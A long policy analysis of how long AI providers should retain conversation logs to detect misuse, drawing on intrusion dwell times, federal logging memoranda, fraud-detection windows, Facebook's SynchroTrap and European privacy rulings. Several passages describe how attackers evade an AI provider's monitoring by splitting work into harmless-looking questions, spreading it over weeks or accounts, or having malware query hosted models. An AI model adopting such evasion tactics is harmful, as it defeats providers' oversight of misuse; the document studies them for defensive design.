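The clearest case for long retention is BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies planted in American law firms, technology companies and other businesses. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. They used network appliances, which often can't run ordinary security software, and took data in ways that left few traces.

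In many of these cases, the victims had already deleted the logs from the time of the break-in, so investigators could not tell how the spies got in. Keeping logs for 90 days, which Mandiant calls standard, covers less than a quarter of a 393-day intrusion, and Mandiant now advises organisations to keep them much longer. It also warns that a victim who can't show what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and report a larger theft than occurred.

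Yoder and colleagues also found BRICKSTORM in old backups of some machines from which the spies had removed it. They recommend checking a Windows record of which users and machines have connected to a server, because it often goes back much further than the more detailed event logs. An AI provider could likewise keep a minimal record of an account's activity after deleting the text of its conversations.

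Yoder and colleagues found no malware sample or control address that the spies had used against more than one victim, so searching old logs for identifiers from another victim would have achieved little. They recommend searching for behaviour instead, such as an appliance logging in to office computers, which appliances rarely need to do. An AI provider searching for a similarly careful group would need records detailed enough to show what the group was doing, because the group might never repeat the exact wording of its prompts.

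The spies planted one copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had begun investigating, and set it to stay silent until a date months ahead, apparently to help it survive the clean-up. So attackers sometimes wait for months, at least when they break into networks.

The SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2019 and 2020 is a less direct argument for keeping logs longer. Intruders reached US government networks through tampered updates to the SolarWinds company's software and stayed for months. According to PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-21-31*, many agencies had too few records for investigators to reconstruct the intrusion. But a longer retention period helps only if an agency deleted its logs too soon, not if it never recorded the events.

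Detecting the 2023 theft of American officials' email depended even more on what was recorded. Hackers backed by the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's online email service and accessed the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US ambassador to China, at 22 organisations. Fortune (2024) reports that they had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

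The State Department noticed suspicious activity on 15 June 2023. The next day, an alarm written by its own staff, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* says the alarm analysed a record called MailItemsAccessed, which shows when a user or program opens messages. Microsoft did not give this record to every customer. The State Department had it because it was paying for a more expensive tier, according to Mammoth Times. A customer on a cheaper tier would not have had the entries that revealed the intrusion, however long it kept its logs.

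The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that reviewed major incidents for the US government, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the theft. In 2024 Microsoft and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested free access to the more detailed logs with a few federal agencies, and later extended it to all of them (Federal News Network, 2026).

### How long the rules require

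After the SolarWinds breach, the White House budget office set the longest of the general requirements described here. Its memorandum *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), known as M-21-31, required agencies to keep most security logs for 12 months in easily searchable storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage. The budget office revoked it on 22 May 2026. Its replacement, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), more than halves the 30-month total.

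Businesses that handle payment cards follow a separate industry standard. According to Blumira, which sells log-monitoring software, the standard requires them to keep 12 months of logs, with three months of those at hand.

| Rule | Ready to search | Total |
|---|---|---|
| M-21-31, most logs (2021 to May 2026) | 12 months | 30 months |
| M-21-31, full copies of network traffic | | 72 hours |
| M-26-14 (since May 2026) | 6 months | 12 months |
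| Payment card standard | 3 months | 12 months |

These are minimum periods, whereas AI providers mostly publish maximum ones. An agency that keeps its logs for five years complies with M-26-14, but a provider that promised to delete text after 30 days would break that promise by keeping it for 60.

The two-part periods reflect two uses of the logs that Vought distinguishes. Continuous monitoring requires logs that software can search immediately, while investigation after a suspected break-in can wait for staff to retrieve older records from an archive. Live detection and investigation on an AI service differ in a similar way. A provider could let its detectors read the last 30 days of text and lock older text in an archive that staff open only for a particular investigation. That would reduce casual access by employees, but the provider would still hold the text.

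Young's memorandum, M-21-31, explains why agencies need logs but not why they need them for 12 and 18 months. Blumira summarises joint advice from the US National Security Agency and its Australian counterpart that comes closer to a justification. According to that advice, organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and malicious software stays on a network for 70 to 200 days. A 12-month log would cover the 70 to 200 days but not the 18-month delay, while M-21-31's combined 30 months would cover both.

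The new federal minimum is 28 days shorter than the average length of a BRICKSTORM intrusion, which Mandiant had published eight months earlier. An agency that kept logs only as long as M-26-14 requires would probably have lost the record of the break-in by the time it discovered an intrusion of that length. The reasons for the change were cost and practicality. Vought does not claim that intruders have become easier to find, and he warns that AI can help them stay undetected for long periods.

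### What long retention costs

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that only three of 23 agencies had reached the top level of the 2021 rule by the August 2023 deadline. Seventeen were still at level zero. An agency stayed at zero until every one of its systems passed, and one was still there after doing 98% of the work for level one. But officials at 17 agencies also cited a lack of money or other resources, and 17 agencies needed more storage. One agency estimated that it would take more than nine years to comply without more money for contractors.

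Another agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year. To comply, it expected to need to collect 70 terabytes a day. If it kept all of that for 30 months, its stored logs would grow from about 2,600 terabytes to about 64,000, or 25 times as much. Recording more kinds of event accounts for a factor of ten in that increase, and the longer period accounts for a factor of 2.5.

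Vought wrote that M-21-31 had required "the retention of vast quantities of logging data without clear utility". Under the new memorandum, agencies decide which logs they would actually use during an attack. Its time requirements aren't entirely consistent, because the baseline is six months of searchable logs, but agencies can reach the "Advanced" level, the third of four, with only three months. According to Barmettler (2026), agencies have 320 days from 20 August 2026, when CISA published its detailed guidance, to reach that level.

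Some agencies may not be able to delete logs sooner. The National Archives, which sets rules for government records, has required agencies to keep cybersecurity event logs for 30 months, as PUPUWEB reported. Vought notes that agencies that meet the new minimum must still follow other records rules. If the Archives' requirement still applies, agencies will save money mainly by moving logs to cheaper storage or collecting fewer of them.

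Storage is probably a smaller obstacle for an AI provider. A service with 200 million sessions a day, each containing 10 kilobytes of text (roughly 1,700 words), would produce 2 terabytes a day, less than a third of what the agency in GAO's example collected. AI agents that work for hours produce much longer records, and searching text with a model costs far more than storing it. But lack of storage is unlikely to be the reason a large provider deletes conversations after 30 days.

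CISA's guidance is more useful to AI providers on log quality than on how long to keep logs. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports CISA's warning that an organisation can collect a log and still be unable to use it, for example because it arrives too late or is summarised too vaguely for an investigation. CISA also wants agencies to treat an AI system's conclusions as derived from the original record and to keep the two linked, so that a person can check and challenge the conclusions. An AI provider cannot keep that link once it has deleted the text behind a classifier score. Under Anthropic's limits for flagged chats, for example, a score could outlast the text by five years, during which nobody could check whether it was right.

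### How far the comparison holds for AI

Network logs and AI logs differ most in what they contain. M-21-31 required agencies to keep most logs for 30 months, but full copies of network traffic, which can include the text of messages and files, for only 72 hours. A stored conversation with an AI model is more like those copies than like a list of logins, so anyone who cites the 30-month rule as a precedent for keeping conversations should also mention the 72-hour one. PUPUWEB presents the shorter period as a compromise between storage and the needs of investigators, and agencies could keep the copies longer, so it isn't a precedent for protecting privacy.

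The two kinds of record also overlap. M-21-31 covered the commands that users typed, the addresses of web pages they visited, and the subject lines of their emails. These can reveal a great deal about a person, and M-26-14 calls for guidance on protecting sensitive data in logs. But most log entries record only that something happened, whereas a person might describe an illness in detail to an AI model or give it a company's unpublished accounts. A year of stolen conversations would usually reveal far more than a year of stolen login records.

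On the other hand, an AI provider may need less history to recognise an attack, because it may receive the attacker's instructions directly. A network defender usually has to infer an intruder's purpose from traces, such as a login at an odd hour. Mandiant describes a malicious program called QUIETVAULT that looked for AI tools on the victim's computer and used one to search for passwords and access codes. If such a tool sends its prompts to a hosted model, the provider's log would contain the thief's request in plain words, while the victim's network log might show only a routine connection to an AI company. In the earlier calculation, one such exchange would count as far more evidence than a weak flag, so the provider could detect the attack much sooner.

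That advantage shrinks when the attacker divides the work into harmless-looking questions. A network intruder also has no right to be on the network, so once investigators identify the intruder's account or machine, they can treat everything the intruder did as part of the attack. An AI provider's suspect is often a paying customer who also does ordinary work, so the provider has to judge what each request was for. Older logs therefore add innocent requests that the provider's investigators have to read and might mistake for misuse.

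A network intruder may also have more control over the record than an AI user does. Mandiant has seen intruders erase logs on machines they had taken over, and it advises organisations to send copies to a central store immediately. An API customer can't erase the AI provider's log in this way, but a chat app user can delete conversations.

Dwell times are most useful to an AI provider when it is working backwards from someone else's discovery. A company that finds an intruder after four months may ask the provider whether the intruder used the provider's model. In the invented payroll case, the user asked the first question on day 1 and broke in on day 25. The table uses Mandiant's dwell times to show how old that first question would be when the company discovered the break-in.

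| Time until the company notices | Day of discovery | Age of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, the median for all cases in 2025 | Day 39 | 38 days |
| 122 days, the median for espionage in 2025 | Day 147 | 146 days |
| 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average | Day 418 | 417 days |

A 30-day log would have lost the first question in all three cases, and would still contain the second question, from day 22, only in the first case. These are the best outcomes, because they assume the company contacts the provider on the day it finds the intruder. In practice, investigators would first have to find some sign that the intruder had used AI, which could take weeks.

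It is uncertain how often this would matter. Mandiant found that attackers increasingly use AI to research targets and write malicious software, but it attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human mistakes and weak systems. A 180-day log would cover a typical espionage case with about a month to spare. To cover the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, a provider would have to keep everyone's conversations for almost 14 months, longer than the US government now requires its agencies to keep network logs.

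## What has fraud detection learned about how far back to look?

Banks detect stolen cards by comparing hours, days or weeks of payments, while frauds by a company's own staff typically run for about a year before anyone notices. An AI provider can't use either timescale to decide how long to keep conversations, because fraud usually leaves missing money that someone can find later, and harmful AI use often doesn't. The methods used in fraud detection are more useful than the durations, especially storing counts and totals instead of full records.

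### Card fraud

Payments made with a stolen card often look normal one at a time. In *Transaction aggregation as a strategy for credit card fraud detection*, Whitrow, Hand and Juszczak (2009) proposed checking each new payment together with the number and total value of the customer's other recent payments, sometimes only those of the same type or in the same country. They used windows of 24, 60 and 168 hours (one week).

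Short and long windows catch different patterns of fraud. Suppose a cardholder makes two purchases a day, and a thief adds six in three hours. The three-hour count jumps from its usual zero or one to at least six, while the weekly count rises only from 14 to 20. If the thief instead adds one purchase a day, the three-hour counts look normal, but the weekly count rises to 21.

In *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection*, Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues (2016) describe using eight windows, from one hour to a week. They tested the approach on 236,735 payments from a European card processor, of which 1.5% were fraudulent. They measured the money saved, defined as the fraud stopped minus the cost of checking alarms. Adding the counts and totals raised savings by 201% on average, compared with judging each payment alone. A 201% increase would triple the savings, although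 elsewhere the paper describes them as doubled.

Either result strongly supports looking at more than one payment. But Correa Bahnsen and colleagues could not discuss what each count or total contributed, because the data came from a financial institution. So the test doesn't show whether a week of history caught more fraud than a day would have.

*Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey of the field, found no consensus on the best intervals to look back over and reports that researchers usually apply rules of thumb of days, weeks or months. *Credit card fraud detection through parenclitic network analysis* (2017) uses each card's averages over the previous month. *On the Potential of Network-Based Features for Fraud Detection* (2024) uses data from the bank ING to compare a customer's average spending over the past seven days with the average over a longer period.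 Card researchers have far better data than AI providers, yet they too seem to choose their windows largely by convention.

Customers' habits change, which is a reason to keep windows short. Whitrow and colleagues also argued that a total over 101 payments is unlikely to be more informative than a total over 100. *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) gives older payments exponentially less weight even inside the window. If the weight halved every week, for example, a three-week-old payment would count an eighth as much as a new one.

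An AI provider could use this kind of forgetting to keep its profile of an API key's normal use up to date. It would work badly in the invented payroll case, where the first question matters as much after three weeks as on day 1.

### Why records outlive the window

A bank also needs old payments to train its detector. The detector learns from payments labelled as fraudulent or honest, and those labels arrive late. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) left seven days between the payments used to prepare the detector and those used to test it, to allow for the week or so investigators need to check the alarms.

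Many of that study's counts covered only 24 hours. But its training payments began on 1 March 2015 and its test began on 8 May, so the oldest training records were 68 days old when the test started. A bank that trains a detector this way needs more than two months of records, even if the detector looks back only one day.

The bank could delete payment details sooner if it saved each payment's counts and totals when the payment occurred and added the label later. But it would need the original records to try a new window or a new way of grouping payments.

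Training is therefore another reason for an AI provider to keep logs, besides live detection, investigation and retrospective search. In the payroll case, nobody can label the two questions as part of an attack until the company discovers the break-in on day 45. A provider with a 30-day log would have deleted the first question by then, so it could not train a detector on the pair. If it still had both questions, it could save them as an example and delete everyone else's old text, since recent conversations would supply plenty of harmless examples.

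### Workplace fraud

Employee theft is a closer match for slow misuse, because employees have legitimate access and mix their thefts with ordinary work. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about such cases every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, down from 18 months in the 2016 edition but unchanged since 2022.

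The table combines some of ACFE's groups, so two rows give a range of median losses.

| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7 to 12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13 to 24 months | 22% | $150,000 to $168,000 |
| 25 to 60 months | 17% | $250,000 to $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

A company that kept records for one year would have the whole history of 56% of these frauds when they were discovered. Keeping records for five years would raise that to 95%.

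The sample probably makes workplace fraud look longer than it is, because ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case completed in a 21-month period, and large losses tend to come from long frauds. But the survey also leaves out cases that nobody has discovered, as the figures for network break-ins do, and this probably makes fraud look shorter.

Frauds lasted a median of 9 months at companies that actively monitored and analysed their data, compared with 16 months at companies that did not. Some of the difference may come from other controls, since a company that pays for data analysis probably also has better auditors. Tips from employees, customers and others uncovered 43% of the frauds, far more than automated monitoring did.

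A smaller study of American financial fraud found much longer durations. Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 67 frauds by insiders, mostly at banks and other financial firms, using US Secret Service case files. In the 47 cases with enough dates, detection came an average of almost 32 months after the first known theft. ACFE's median for banking and financial services is 8 months.

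Nearly all of the cases in the older study ended in a criminal conviction. That is a more likely reason for this gap than a few very long cases pulling up the average, since about half of the study's cases lasted at least 32 months. Cummings and colleagues warn that victims often don't pursue small thefts, so prosecuted cases may be unusual. It would be a mistake to treat 32 months as the normal length of fraud at a bank.

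The study is more useful for its evidence on how far apart the thefts were, which is missing from published cases of AI misuse. Excluding one extreme case, frauds that lasted at least 32 months involved 58 thefts on average, or fewer than two a month. The fraud with the fewest thefts had 18, or less than one every seven weeks. So some people misuse a system slowly enough that a 30-day window would usually contain at most one harmful act.

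Cummings and colleagues call this approach "low and slow" and report that it did more damage. The longer half of the cases cost victims about $479,000 on average, compared with $383,000 for the shorter half. But they found no definite correlation between duration and damage, and the sample is so small that a few large thefts could explain the difference.

Software detected only 6% of the frauds in the study, and investigators are known to have used transaction, database or access logs in only 20%. Logs were decisive in some of those cases. In one, a branch manager gave an identity thief the details of 25 customers over three months. After customers complained, investigators traced the leak to the manager through the bank's record of who had opened which accounts, without needing to know what the manager and the thief had said to each other.

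Victims also took nearly five months, on average, to report a fraud to the police after discovering it. By then, the first theft would have been about 37 months old.

### Split deposits and five-year records

Under money laundering rules, a detection window and a retention period can differ greatly in length. The US Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations have long required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and to keep the required records for five years. Some customers split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid a report, a crime called structuring.

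To counter this, a bank must add together the cash deposits that it knows one person made, or had others make, on the same business day. Someone who deposits $6,000 at each of three branches on Monday counts as having deposited $18,000, even if the money goes into three different accounts. But if the same customer deposits $6,000 a day from Monday to Wednesday, no day's total reaches the limit. The bank then has to notice the pattern and report it as suspicious.

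A bank needs only one day of records to calculate the daily total. Keeping them for the rest of the five years mainly helps investigators, who may need to trace the money long after the deposit. Because a bank must verify its customers' identities, it can also add up one person's deposits more reliably than an AI provider can link one person's accounts.

### Facebook accounts that act together

Facebook has dealt with a problem closer to account linking. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that found groups of fake or hijacked accounts on Facebook and Instagram. It looked for accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time, such as "liking" one page or uploading spam photos from one network address.

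SynchroTrap reduces each action to the account that acted, the time, and the page or address involved. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same page or address and happen close together in time. The researchers tried limits of ten minutes, one hour and five hours, but did not publish the settings that Facebook used.

The system then measures how similar two accounts are over a longer period, such as a week, by dividing their matching actions by all their distinct actions:

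`similarity = matches / (actions by A + actions by B − matches)`

If two accounts each took ten actions and eight of them matched, their similarity would be 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or 67%. SynchroTrap connects every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and treats accounts joined by a chain of connections as one group. Facebook's security team ignored groups of fewer than 200 accounts, because almost all accounts in the larger groups were malicious.

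SynchroTrap makes its weekly comparison by adding up daily counts, so it doesn't have to reread the week's activity. Each day it stores the number of matches for each similar pair of accounts and the number of actions each account took. An AI provider could do much the same for accounts that send near-identical prompts by comparing each day's text, saving the number of matches and deleting the text. But investigators would then have little to read when a weekly total triggered an alert. Facebook avoided that problem because it could go back to the full action log for details of the attackers' machines.

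In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's existing methods had missed about 1.9 million of those accounts, although two of the five features SynchroTrap covered previously had no dedicated defence.

Specialists inspected random samples of the flagged accounts and judged 99% to 100% of them malicious, depending on the feature. If the samples were representative, Facebook wrongly flagged about 9,000 accounts that month. It limited the harm by giving flagged users a test, such as a CAPTCHA puzzle, instead of banning them. But some attackers also passed, and 5% to 15% of the detected accounts were caught a second time.

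These figures do not show how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could spread their actions over more time or more network addresses. They argue that this is expensive, because attackers rent machines by the hour and their customers want a certain number of likes by a deadline. They also prove an upper limit on how many accounts could use one page or address in a week without detection, but with their example of one-hour matching windows, that limit has 50 digits, so it offers no practical protection.

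A week was long enough for SynchroTrap because the attackers needed to act quickly and used many accounts. The companies that distilled Claude through thousands of accounts had similar needs, and a system like SynchroTrap might well have found them. It would not find the payroll user, who has at most two accounts and never sends the same question twice.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

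The fields differ in what they record, and in how anyone learns that a suspicion was right.

| Field | Main records | Activity examined together | How misuse comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Amount, time, merchant, country | An hour to about a month | Cardholders' complaints, checks on alarms |
| Workplace fraud | Payments, invoices, access records | No standard window | Tips, audits, missing money |
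| Money laundering | Cash amounts, dates, identities | One business day for the cash rule | Banks' reports, criminal investigations |
| Fake social media accounts | Account, time, page or address | About a week | Automated grouping, staff checks |
| AI services | Often the full conversation | Mostly undisclosed | Classifiers, staff judgement, outside tips |

The first four fields rely mostly on short, structured records. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues list 15 typical facts about a card payment, including the customer's age and gender but not what the customer bought. A payment to a clinic may reveal an illness, but such records usually reveal much less than a conversation with an AI model. The five-year rule for banks is therefore a poor precedent for keeping conversations that long, though a better one for keeping payment details and links between accounts.

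Like card companies, an AI provider could use several time windows at once. For each account, it could count the weak classifier flags in the past hour, day, week and month, and keep the counts after deleting the text. The short windows would catch a thief who uses a stolen key heavily for an afternoon, and the long ones would catch users who spread their misuse over days or weeks. Extra windows would cost little but, like extra running scores, they add false alarms.

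An AI provider would find it harder than a bank to choose among those windows. A cardholder who sees a strange payment has a good reason to report it, so the bank learns which alarms were right and which frauds it missed. Someone whose payroll system has been robbed may never find out that the thief used an AI model, let alone which one. Without reports from victims, a provider can compare windows only on the misuse it already knows about.

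Missing money can also expose a fraud years after the detector missed it. Cummings and colleagues describe an accountant who put a fake employee on a client company's payroll and collected the wages for six years. The company's owner found out when she was preparing to buy a house and noticed a large amount of cash missing from a company account. Any one of those payments was evidence of theft because the employee did not exist, but a single question to an AI about payroll software shows almost nothing.

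## What does privacy law allow and require?

European privacy law sets no fixed number of days for keeping AI conversations. A provider may keep them as long as it can show it needs them for a stated purpose. A provider could probably justify keeping everyone's text for 30 days to find misuse, but it would struggle to justify 12 months and almost certainly fail to justify five years. It could usually keep scores and records of banned accounts for longer. These estimates are based on rulings about other kinds of data, because no European regulator or court appears to have decided how long a provider may keep chats for safety.

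### How the GDPR sets a limit

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including chats and classifier scores linked to an account. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, called the "controller", must state a specific purpose, collect only what that purpose requires (data minimisation), and delete or anonymise the data once the purpose no longer requires it (storage limitation).

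The retention period therefore depends on how the controller words its purpose. A regulator can check the period against a purpose such as "connecting requests that one user spreads over several weeks", but "safety" is too vague to show whether a provider needs a week of text or a decade. The EDPB, the board of the EU's national privacy regulators, considers even "combating fraud" too vague in its draft guidelines of October 2024.

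The controller also needs a legal basis. Consent is a poor basis for catching attackers, who would refuse it, so providers are more likely to rely on "legitimate interest", which has a three-step test. The interest must be lawful, real and clearly stated. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the controller's interest.

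Two recitals (explanatory notes in the law's preamble) help with the first step. Recital 47 recognises an interest in preventing fraud, and Recital 49 recognises one in network and information security. The EDPB adds that a service provider may have a legitimate interest in making sure customers don't misuse its service. A provider that relies on any of these interests still has to pass the other two steps.

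In practice, many companies fail them. *One-stop-shop Case Digest Legitimate interest* (McIntyre, 2026) reviewed 67 European decisions. Regulators almost always accepted the company's interest as legitimate, but they often found that the company had collected or kept more data than it needed. Companies that wrote their assessment only after a regulator started asking questions almost always lost.

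Users can also object when a provider relies on legitimate interest to process their data. The provider must then stop unless it can show "compelling" grounds, a higher standard than the legitimate interest test. The EDPB suggests that protecting a company's systems from a serious threat might qualify. Without such an exception, an attacker could escape monitoring by sending an objection.

### Thirty days, twelve months and five years of text

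The first step is the same for all three periods. An AI provider has a legitimate interest in storing chats to stop misuse of its own service, for example by closing hackers' accounts, but probably not in storing them in case the police ask for evidence. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a commercial company generally can't rely on legitimate interest to collect data for fighting crime unrelated to its business.

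The provider can argue that keeping 30 days of text is necessary because some attacks, as Anthropic points out, show up only across many requests. A regulator might reply that the provider could keep a running score instead of the text, but a score would miss cases like the two payroll questions. The regulator could still ask why the provider needs 30 days rather than 14, which is hard to answer without published detection rates.

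In the balancing step, automatic deletion after a month and tight limits on staff access both favour the provider. However, the EDPB doesn't count measures that the GDPR already requires, such as ordinary security, as extra protection in the provider's favour. An optional measure, such as letting customers control their own encryption keys, might count. The EDPB also expects children's interests to prevail over a company's in most conflicts, so a chat service for teenagers would need a stronger case.

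To justify keeping chats for 12 months, the provider could cite the 122-day median for espionage inside networks, but that figure doesn't measure how often a year-old chat would help solve a break-in. A regulator would probably ask why the provider couldn't keep only flagged text, or only metadata, after the first month. McIntyre cites a Polish decision against a bank that kept former customers' details for six years in case of a legal claim, although nothing suggested anyone would make one.

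The harm from a leak also grows with the retention period. A service with 200 million sessions a day would hold 6 billion sessions after 30 days and 73 billion after a year. France's privacy regulator ruled against a scooter rental company that recorded each active scooter's location every 30 seconds and kept the data for 24 months, which was more than it needed to deal with theft. Conversations can reveal at least as much as location data. Keeping a year of text might be defensible for a narrow group, such as users of a model with unusual hacking abilities, but probably not for everyone.

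Keeping five years of text, or about 365 billion sessions, would mainly help with retrospective searches. That old text might one day be useful does not make keeping it necessary. Banks can keep payment records that long because the law requires it, but AI providers have no equivalent duty. Anthropic's five-year limit for training data is not a precedent either, because it depends on the user's permission and serves a different purpose.

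Sensitive information could weaken the legal case for keeping logs for even 30 days. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, religion and sex lives. The GDPR forbids the use of such information unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and a company's legitimate interest is not on the list. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that this ban covers a whole set of data collected together if the set contains even one sensitive item that the company can't separate from the rest. Applied literally to chats, this ruling could prohibit even a one-day safety log. No regulator appears to have taken that position, but a provider that filtered out medical and other intimate conversations early would have a stronger defence.

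### Scores, flags and banned accounts

Keeping only scores is easier to justify than keeping text, because scores reveal far less and so are the less intrusive option. A provider could also calculate how long to keep them. If the faint campaign described earlier takes 167 days to detect on average, the provider has a specific reason to keep a running score for about that long, or longer if it also wants to catch slower campaigns.

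A misuse score can harm someone if it wrongly marks them as a suspect. McIntyre describes a ride-hailing company whose drivers rated passengers. Estonia's regulator accepted the ratings only after the company explained how it calculated them and how long it kept them, let passengers challenge them, and arranged for staff to review automatic suspensions. An AI provider would probably need similar protections. It could keep the exact threshold secret from attackers, but hiding the scoring itself would be risky. Lithuania's regulator accepted a second-hand marketplace's aim of keeping its site safe but rejected its practice of secretly making some users' posts less visible.

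The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and a provider can't check a disputed score after deleting the flagged chat behind it. Keeping flagged text for two years is easier to defend than keeping everyone's text that long, because the provider has some reason to suspect each flagged user. That reason is weak if the classifier flags 1% of ordinary sessions.

Providers can keep records of banned users longest. *Case Studies Erasure*, from Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, describes a complaint about Twitter. Twitter had suspended a user for hateful conduct and kept the user's email address and phone number indefinitely to stop them from opening a new account. In 2022 the regulator accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for this and found that Twitter had kept no more data than it needed.

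Tinder keeps a small amount of data on banned users for five years, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2022). The case ended in a settlement, so it isn't a ruling that five years is lawful. McIntyre also found two decisions that let companies keep past customers' card numbers or email addresses in scrambled form to prevent repeated free trials. An AI provider could store the payment details that link banned accounts the same way.

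Deleting data early can break privacy law. In September 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that Microsoft had acted unlawfully by deleting a user's files after the user had asked for a copy of their data. The Commission ordered Microsoft to explain more clearly how long it keeps data from accounts it closes for breaking its rules.

### Does safety justify keeping everyone's text?

Regulators' decisions support two answers. The more permissive one draws on decisions about fraud prevention, where McIntyre found that regulators gave companies considerable latitude. In one German case, an auction site scanned every visitor's computer for signs that someone else was controlling it. The regulator approved, even though no visitor was under suspicion and an ordinary user wouldn't have expected the scan.

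*Breyer*, a 2016 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, also helps providers. The German government had stored the network addresses of visitors to its websites to defend against attacks. The Court held that such addresses can be personal data, but that German law was too strict because it did not let website operators weigh their interest in keeping a site running against visitors' privacy. But the judgment set no retention period, and a network address reveals much less than a conversation.

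The stricter answer draws on a Bavarian decision about Worldcoin, which identifies people by scanning their irises. Worldcoin wanted to keep the iris codes of everyone who closed an account, so that banned users couldn't return under a new name. The regulator accepted the aim but objected that keeping everyone's codes would place every user under "general suspicion". Worldcoin could instead check whether any connected service had banned a particular person, and delete the code if none had.

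An AI provider that stores everyone's text is open to the same objection, but it can't use Worldcoin's alternative of looking up existing bans. Nobody can know on day 1 whether a question about payroll software will matter on day 22. Unlike a chat deleted after 30 days, an iris code also identifies a person for life.

Critics of long retention also cite judgments on phone and internet records. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made telecoms companies store records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled out national laws requiring similar blanket storage to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed exceptions, including temporary blanket storage during a serious threat to national security. In 2024 it also allowed general storage of network addresses to fight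 ordinary crime, provided companies keep them strictly separate from other data.

All of these judgments concern retention that governments ordered so that authorities could use the records, so they don't directly restrict a company that keeps logs for its own purposes. But they support an argument by comparison. The telecoms records showed who contacted whom, when and where, but not what anyone said. If a state may not require such records to be kept on everyone to fight serious crime, a company needs a strong reason to keep everyone's words.

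The argument that privacy law allows the provider to keep users' text is more convincing for 30 days, because no other method connects harmless-looking requests as well and the intrusion on privacy ends within a month. It is much less convincing for a year, because by then the provider has had time to separate the suspicious text from the rest.

### When a provider stops being a mere processor

When a business customer such as a law firm uses an AI model to summarise a witness statement, the firm is normally the controller. The AI provider is a "processor", which handles the data only on the firm's instructions. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, interprets Anthropic's privacy policy this way, which means business customers have a controller's duties and need a processing contract with Anthropic.

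If the provider then stores the witness statement for 30 days to look for hackers, it is processing the statement for its own purpose. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. Anthropic requires retention for use of its most capable models and says the purpose is to support "our safety work", which suggests that Anthropic chose the purpose. The French AI company Mistral's contract, as quoted by ConductAtlas, explicitly makes Mistral the controller for abuse monitoring on its API unless the customer has zero data retention.

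A provider could argue that it remains a processor because the customer agreed to the monitoring and because processors must keep their services secure. This argument is fairly strong when the provider is looking for a stolen key, which protects the customer, but weaker when it is checking whether the customer is the attacker, since few customers would instruct a provider to investigate them.

Becoming a controller brings several duties. According to GDPR Register, a provider that uses customers' data to improve its models has to demonstrate its own lawful basis, transparency, data minimisation, retention controls and risk assessments. The same reasoning should apply to safety monitoring. The provider would also have to deal with requests from people it has no relationship with. For example, the witness in the law firm's document may never have heard of the provider and would hardly expect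 it to have a copy.

The customer needs a legal basis for passing the data to another controller, and may have promised its own clients confidentiality. Some institutions avoid the problem by refusing abuse monitoring. EDPS (2026), a privacy notice from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes GPT@EC, a European Commission AI service. The cloud provider's abuse monitoring is turned off for this service, and the cloud stores neither prompts nor answers.

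### French guidance on logs and an Italian fine

The most specific European guidance on security logs comes from France's privacy regulator, the CNIL. *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021) recommends keeping them for six months to a year. The CNIL considers this long enough, in most cases, to identify security breaches without accumulating data that attackers might target. It accepts up to three years in common cases where an organisation uses the logs to check for misuse by its own staff and can demonstrate the risk.

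An organisation can keep logs longer than these periods if it documents precise reasons. The CNIL gives the example of analysing a suspected attack after new knowledge about the threat emerges, which closely resembles retrospective search. But it does not accept the time limit for prosecuting a crime as a sufficient reason by itself.

This guidance covers records of who opened or changed which data in an application, and when, so it does not justify keeping chats for a year. The CNIL advises against copying the data itself into the log. If an organisation deletes the underlying data in less than six months, the CNIL recommends leaving personal details from it out of the log, or using identifiers that are hard to trace back to a person. For an AI provider, this supports keeping metadata for up to a year after deleting the chat text. Mondaq reports that the CNIL repeated the same range in 2026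 for logs from software that filters employees' web traffic.

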